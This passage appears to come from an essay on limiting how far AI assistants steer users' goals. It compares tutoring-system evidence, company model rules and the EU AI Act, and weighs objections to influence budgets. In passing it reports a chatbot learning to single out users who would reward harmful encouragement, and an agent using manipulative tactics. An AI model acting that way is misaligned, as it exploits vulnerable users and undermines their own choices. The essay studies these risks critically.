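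Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that doing nothing is the only policy that passes in their example of Bob and the conspiracy theories. The example of the AI trainer that nudges Diana to exercise has the same numbers, so the trainer would fail too. They had hoped to allow some influence, since beneficial influence may be the main purpose of a teaching assistant or a therapy chatbot. They add that if no action in some area is unambiguously good, developers may want to consider whether to build the system.

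Inaction is also hard to define once a user has asked an assistant a question. It might mean that the assistant refuses to answer, gives only the fact requested, or never existed. Carroll and colleagues recommend more caution in such cases, which could mean caution nearly everywhere people use assistants.

### Rules borrowed from tutors

Designers of tutoring software have tried more practical ways to limit a system's control. At least five could become rules for assistants, though the evidence for them varies a lot.

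An assistant could make suggestions only when the user asks, or when the user could lose a lot without them. Frequent prompting annoyed many of MetaTutor's students without clearly improving their learning. But students using the Geometry Cognitive Tutor often failed to ask for hints they needed, and a system that waits for questions won't help people who don't know they have a problem.

The man who asks about notice periods could be one of them. Suppose he would lose a £4,000 bonus by resigning this month, and there is a 10% chance he has forgotten about it, so mentioning it is worth £400 to him on average. Offering to draft his resignation letter saves him perhaps 20 minutes if he is leaving, but may steer him towards resigning if he isn't. Under this rule, the assistant mentions the bonus and doesn't offer to draft the letter.

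The trials of chatbot advice by Luettgau and colleagues and by Maier and colleagues didn't vary whether the chatbot waited for a request, so they can't show what effect the rule would have. Products are moving toward offering help without being asked. For example, a heading in OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) reads "Dots keep looking for ways to help".

When an assistant makes a suggestion, it could show several options and give its reasons. The tutoring evidence for this is mostly about motivation. Borchers and colleagues describe a study by Xie and colleagues that varied how much choice and information learners had in a self-directed Python course. More choice and information went with more engagement and motivation but not with better learning, which Xie and colleagues attributed to the extra burden of making decisions. Users of an assistant would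 also have to spend time and attention on these decisions.

Options help only if they differ in a way that matters, and three versions of a resignation letter don't. Giving reasons can also be a form of persuasion. Students on the Wiski math site accepted more recommendations even when the explanation was empty, so a developer shouldn't take higher acceptance as proof that users understood. The closest test with AI is the experiment in which exposing an agent's manipulative tactics greatly reduced its effect. That supports telling users how a system is trying to influence them, which most explanations don't do.

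A third rule would make choices easy to reverse. Tutoring offers little evidence on this because the stakes of any one problem are so low. Assistants offer better evidence, since some Claude users regretted messages as soon as they had sent them. An assistant could save a resignation letter as a draft, suggest rereading it the next day, and keep the other options visible. This would delay the user, which matters when a job offer expires at midnight.

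Developers have adopted parts of this rule for agents. OpenAI lets users write Custom Rules for their Dots and describes a separate check before a Dot acts. These controls protect users from actions they don't want, but they do much less when a Dot has changed the user's goal, for example if someone wants to move because a Dot showed them apartment listings.

Another option is to restrict only people who choose badly. In Noh and colleagues' simulation, limiting the choice of skills almost eliminated wasted practice for cautious learners and did little harm to most others. Beginners also got most of the gain from the algorithm in Taipei. But a real assistant would first have to identify these people. Suppose 50 of 1,000 users choose badly, and the assistant flags 80% of them but also 10% of everyone else. It would restrict 40 people who need it and 95 who don't.

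The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users learned to recognize the few who would reward harmful encouragement. The same ability could be used to protect people with poor judgment or to exploit them. GPT Tutor avoided this risk by withholding answers from every student, but that gave students no choice. For adults, a restriction is easier to defend when the user has a fact wrong, such as the dose of a medicine, than when the only objection is to the user's goal.

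Finally, an assistant could hand decisions back as its user becomes more able to make them. Students using SQL-Tutor kept choosing suitable problems after they stopped getting help with the choice, and students using the Help Tutor kept their better habits for a month, though only within that software. Borchers and colleagues say evidence is still accumulating on whether heavy reliance on capable systems keeps learners from developing such skills.

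For the woman who writes reports, handing back might mean the assistant drafts everything in the first month, gives only an outline in the second, and comments on her own draft in the third. Her reports would take longer, and the effort would be wasted if she didn't want to improve, so the assistant should ask her first. Neither the Turkish nor the Dutch chatbot trial tested this kind of gradual handover.

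### When a user's goal seems mistaken

Developers' published rules mostly address the narrower question of what a model should do when it thinks a user is making a mistake. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI's October 2026 answer. OpenAI doesn't want a model that follows instructions only literally, but it also objects to one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because such a model substitutes its own judgment for the user's, "risking paternalism or worse".

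OpenAI's example is an angry email that the user might regret. GPT can point out the consequences and help the user reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would conclude as a decision "the user has already made". If the man asks for a resignation letter while he is furious, GPT may mention the bonus or suggest waiting a day, but it should write the letter if he still wants it.

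OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which predates the October revision, describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". This is partly because, if models chose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be settling moral questions for a very large number of people.

These rules restrict overriding users much more than giving them ideas. According to Mowshowitz, GPT should check with the user when it sees a new opportunity the user might want. The unrequested offer of a letter could count as such a check. The Spec covers opinions more directly. Newsroom America reports that GPT should take a particular perspective only when someone explicitly asks for it, and shouldn't infer such a wish from what it thinks people want to hear. Constantin adds that most of the rules are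 defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. A company that builds a product on GPT may therefore be able to relax rules meant to help the product's users.

Mowshowitz's main criticism is that several principles already determine the answers to many of the new examples, so those examples don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The angry email is an easy case, because nearly everyone would welcome a chance to reread it. The case of a calm man who wants to leave a secure job to write poetry is harder, because a warning could protect him or discourage him from something he would never regret.

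Anthropic gives a similar answer in the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude. It asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. Claude can voice concerns but should then generally help in the way the user wants. If a legal activity endangers only the user, Claude should weigh the user's welfare against their autonomy and usually favor autonomy. Anthropic also asks Claude not to encourage reliance that users wouldn't endorse on reflection, which is close to Kanwal and Tran's condition about later endorsement. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action. That difference should matter most in cases that neither company foresaw.

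THE Journal reports in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) that Microsoft's draft code, published in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. A model that followed this code couldn't secretly sabotage the man's letter because it thought he should stay. But it could obey every instruction he gave and still change what he wanted, since the rules THE Journal describes concern obedience and not influence. Microsoft hadn't yet used the draft in training, and plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

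The European Union's AI Act is the only one of the four with legal force. Its ban on manipulation, in effect since February 2025, covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique also distorts people's behavior by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

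The Act has no rule for what an assistant should do about a mistaken goal. An assistant can legally argue with the user openly, and it can also help carry out a bad plan unless other laws forbid it. The offer of a letter would almost certainly be legal too, since it is neither hidden nor deceptive. A violation could be hard to prove, because that requires showing what the person would otherwise have decided. A randomized trial can show this for a group but not for an individual, such as the man who resigned.

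All four sets of rules leave the final decision with the user, at least where no one else is at risk. As described here, none of them limits how far an assistant may influence people through small suggestions that add up. Constantin reports that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec.

### Objections to limiting influence

A budget could protect preferences that don't deserve it. If a man would keep drinking too much without help, an assistant that persuades him to stop has moved him far from the baseline. Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline without intervention is inadequate when people's existing preferences involve addiction, violence or discrimination. Asking the man again from time to time what he wants may not help either. Carroll and colleagues point out that someone whose preferences a system has locked in may keep saying that he wants to stay as he is.

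The budget measures distance from where people would have gone without the assistant, not from where they started, so someone who would have lost interest in drinking anyway can do so without using any of it. But it still limits help for a man who would have kept drinking. It would be better to exempt changes that the user asks for, so that he can ask for help to stop drinking and get as much persuasion as he likes. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting models of preferences include people's wishes about how they want to change, which their own model doesn't express directly. The exemption has to depend on who raised the idea, or an assistant could talk people into asking for its influence.

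Another objection is that the choice of baseline brings back the paternalism that the limits are meant to prevent. Suppose the developer of the office workers' report-writing assistant picks a writing tutor as the baseline and allows a distance of 0.1 bits. In the earlier invented figures, the assistant's users were 0.147 bits away from the tutor's, because far fewer of them still wanted to write their own reports. The assistant breaks the limit because it didn't push people toward writing as hard as the tutor did, so it would have to influence them more to comply.

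Kanwal and Tran accept that these choices are moral and argue that their framework makes them explicit. Their defense is partly fair, because a developer without a budget also decides how much influence is acceptable, without writing it down. But an explicit choice helps users only if they can see it and object. A developer could publish the baseline, report the results against several others, and let users choose between an assistant that coaches and one that just does the work.

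The hardest objection to answer is that people will leave a careful assistant for a less careful competitor if the careful one is annoying enough. Carroll and colleagues expect strong economic incentives that often conflict with users' well-being, and people tend to like the products that influence them most. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred the agreeable model, and some students ignored ChatWise's questions because they wanted to get on with their work.

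Strict limits could then do more harm than mild ones. Suppose a strict assistant leads 2 in 1,000 users into a decision they regret, and an unrestricted rival leads 6 in 1,000 into one. If the strict assistant's friction drives 30% of its users to the rival, the average becomes

0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 6 = 3.2 in 1,000

A milder assistant that kept all its users and had a rate of 3 in 1,000 would do slightly better. These numbers are invented, so a developer would need to know how many people actually switch before using this argument to drop a safeguard.

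Some limits also don't make the assistant harder to use. Leaving out an unrequested offer makes a reply shorter, and putting the options in a neutral order takes the user no extra time. Users' tastes may also adjust. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the warm models lost most of their initial advantage in engagement within a month. Laws that bind every company reduce the advantage a company gains by being careless, although the EU's ban covers only the worst cases.

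Kanwal and Tran would set stricter limits on systems that have more influence. An assistant that converts units or answers one question about notice periods may need hardly any. A Dot that remembers its user, works every day and decides what to show him has many more chances to change what he wants, so he has more reason to accept some inconvenience from limits on it.
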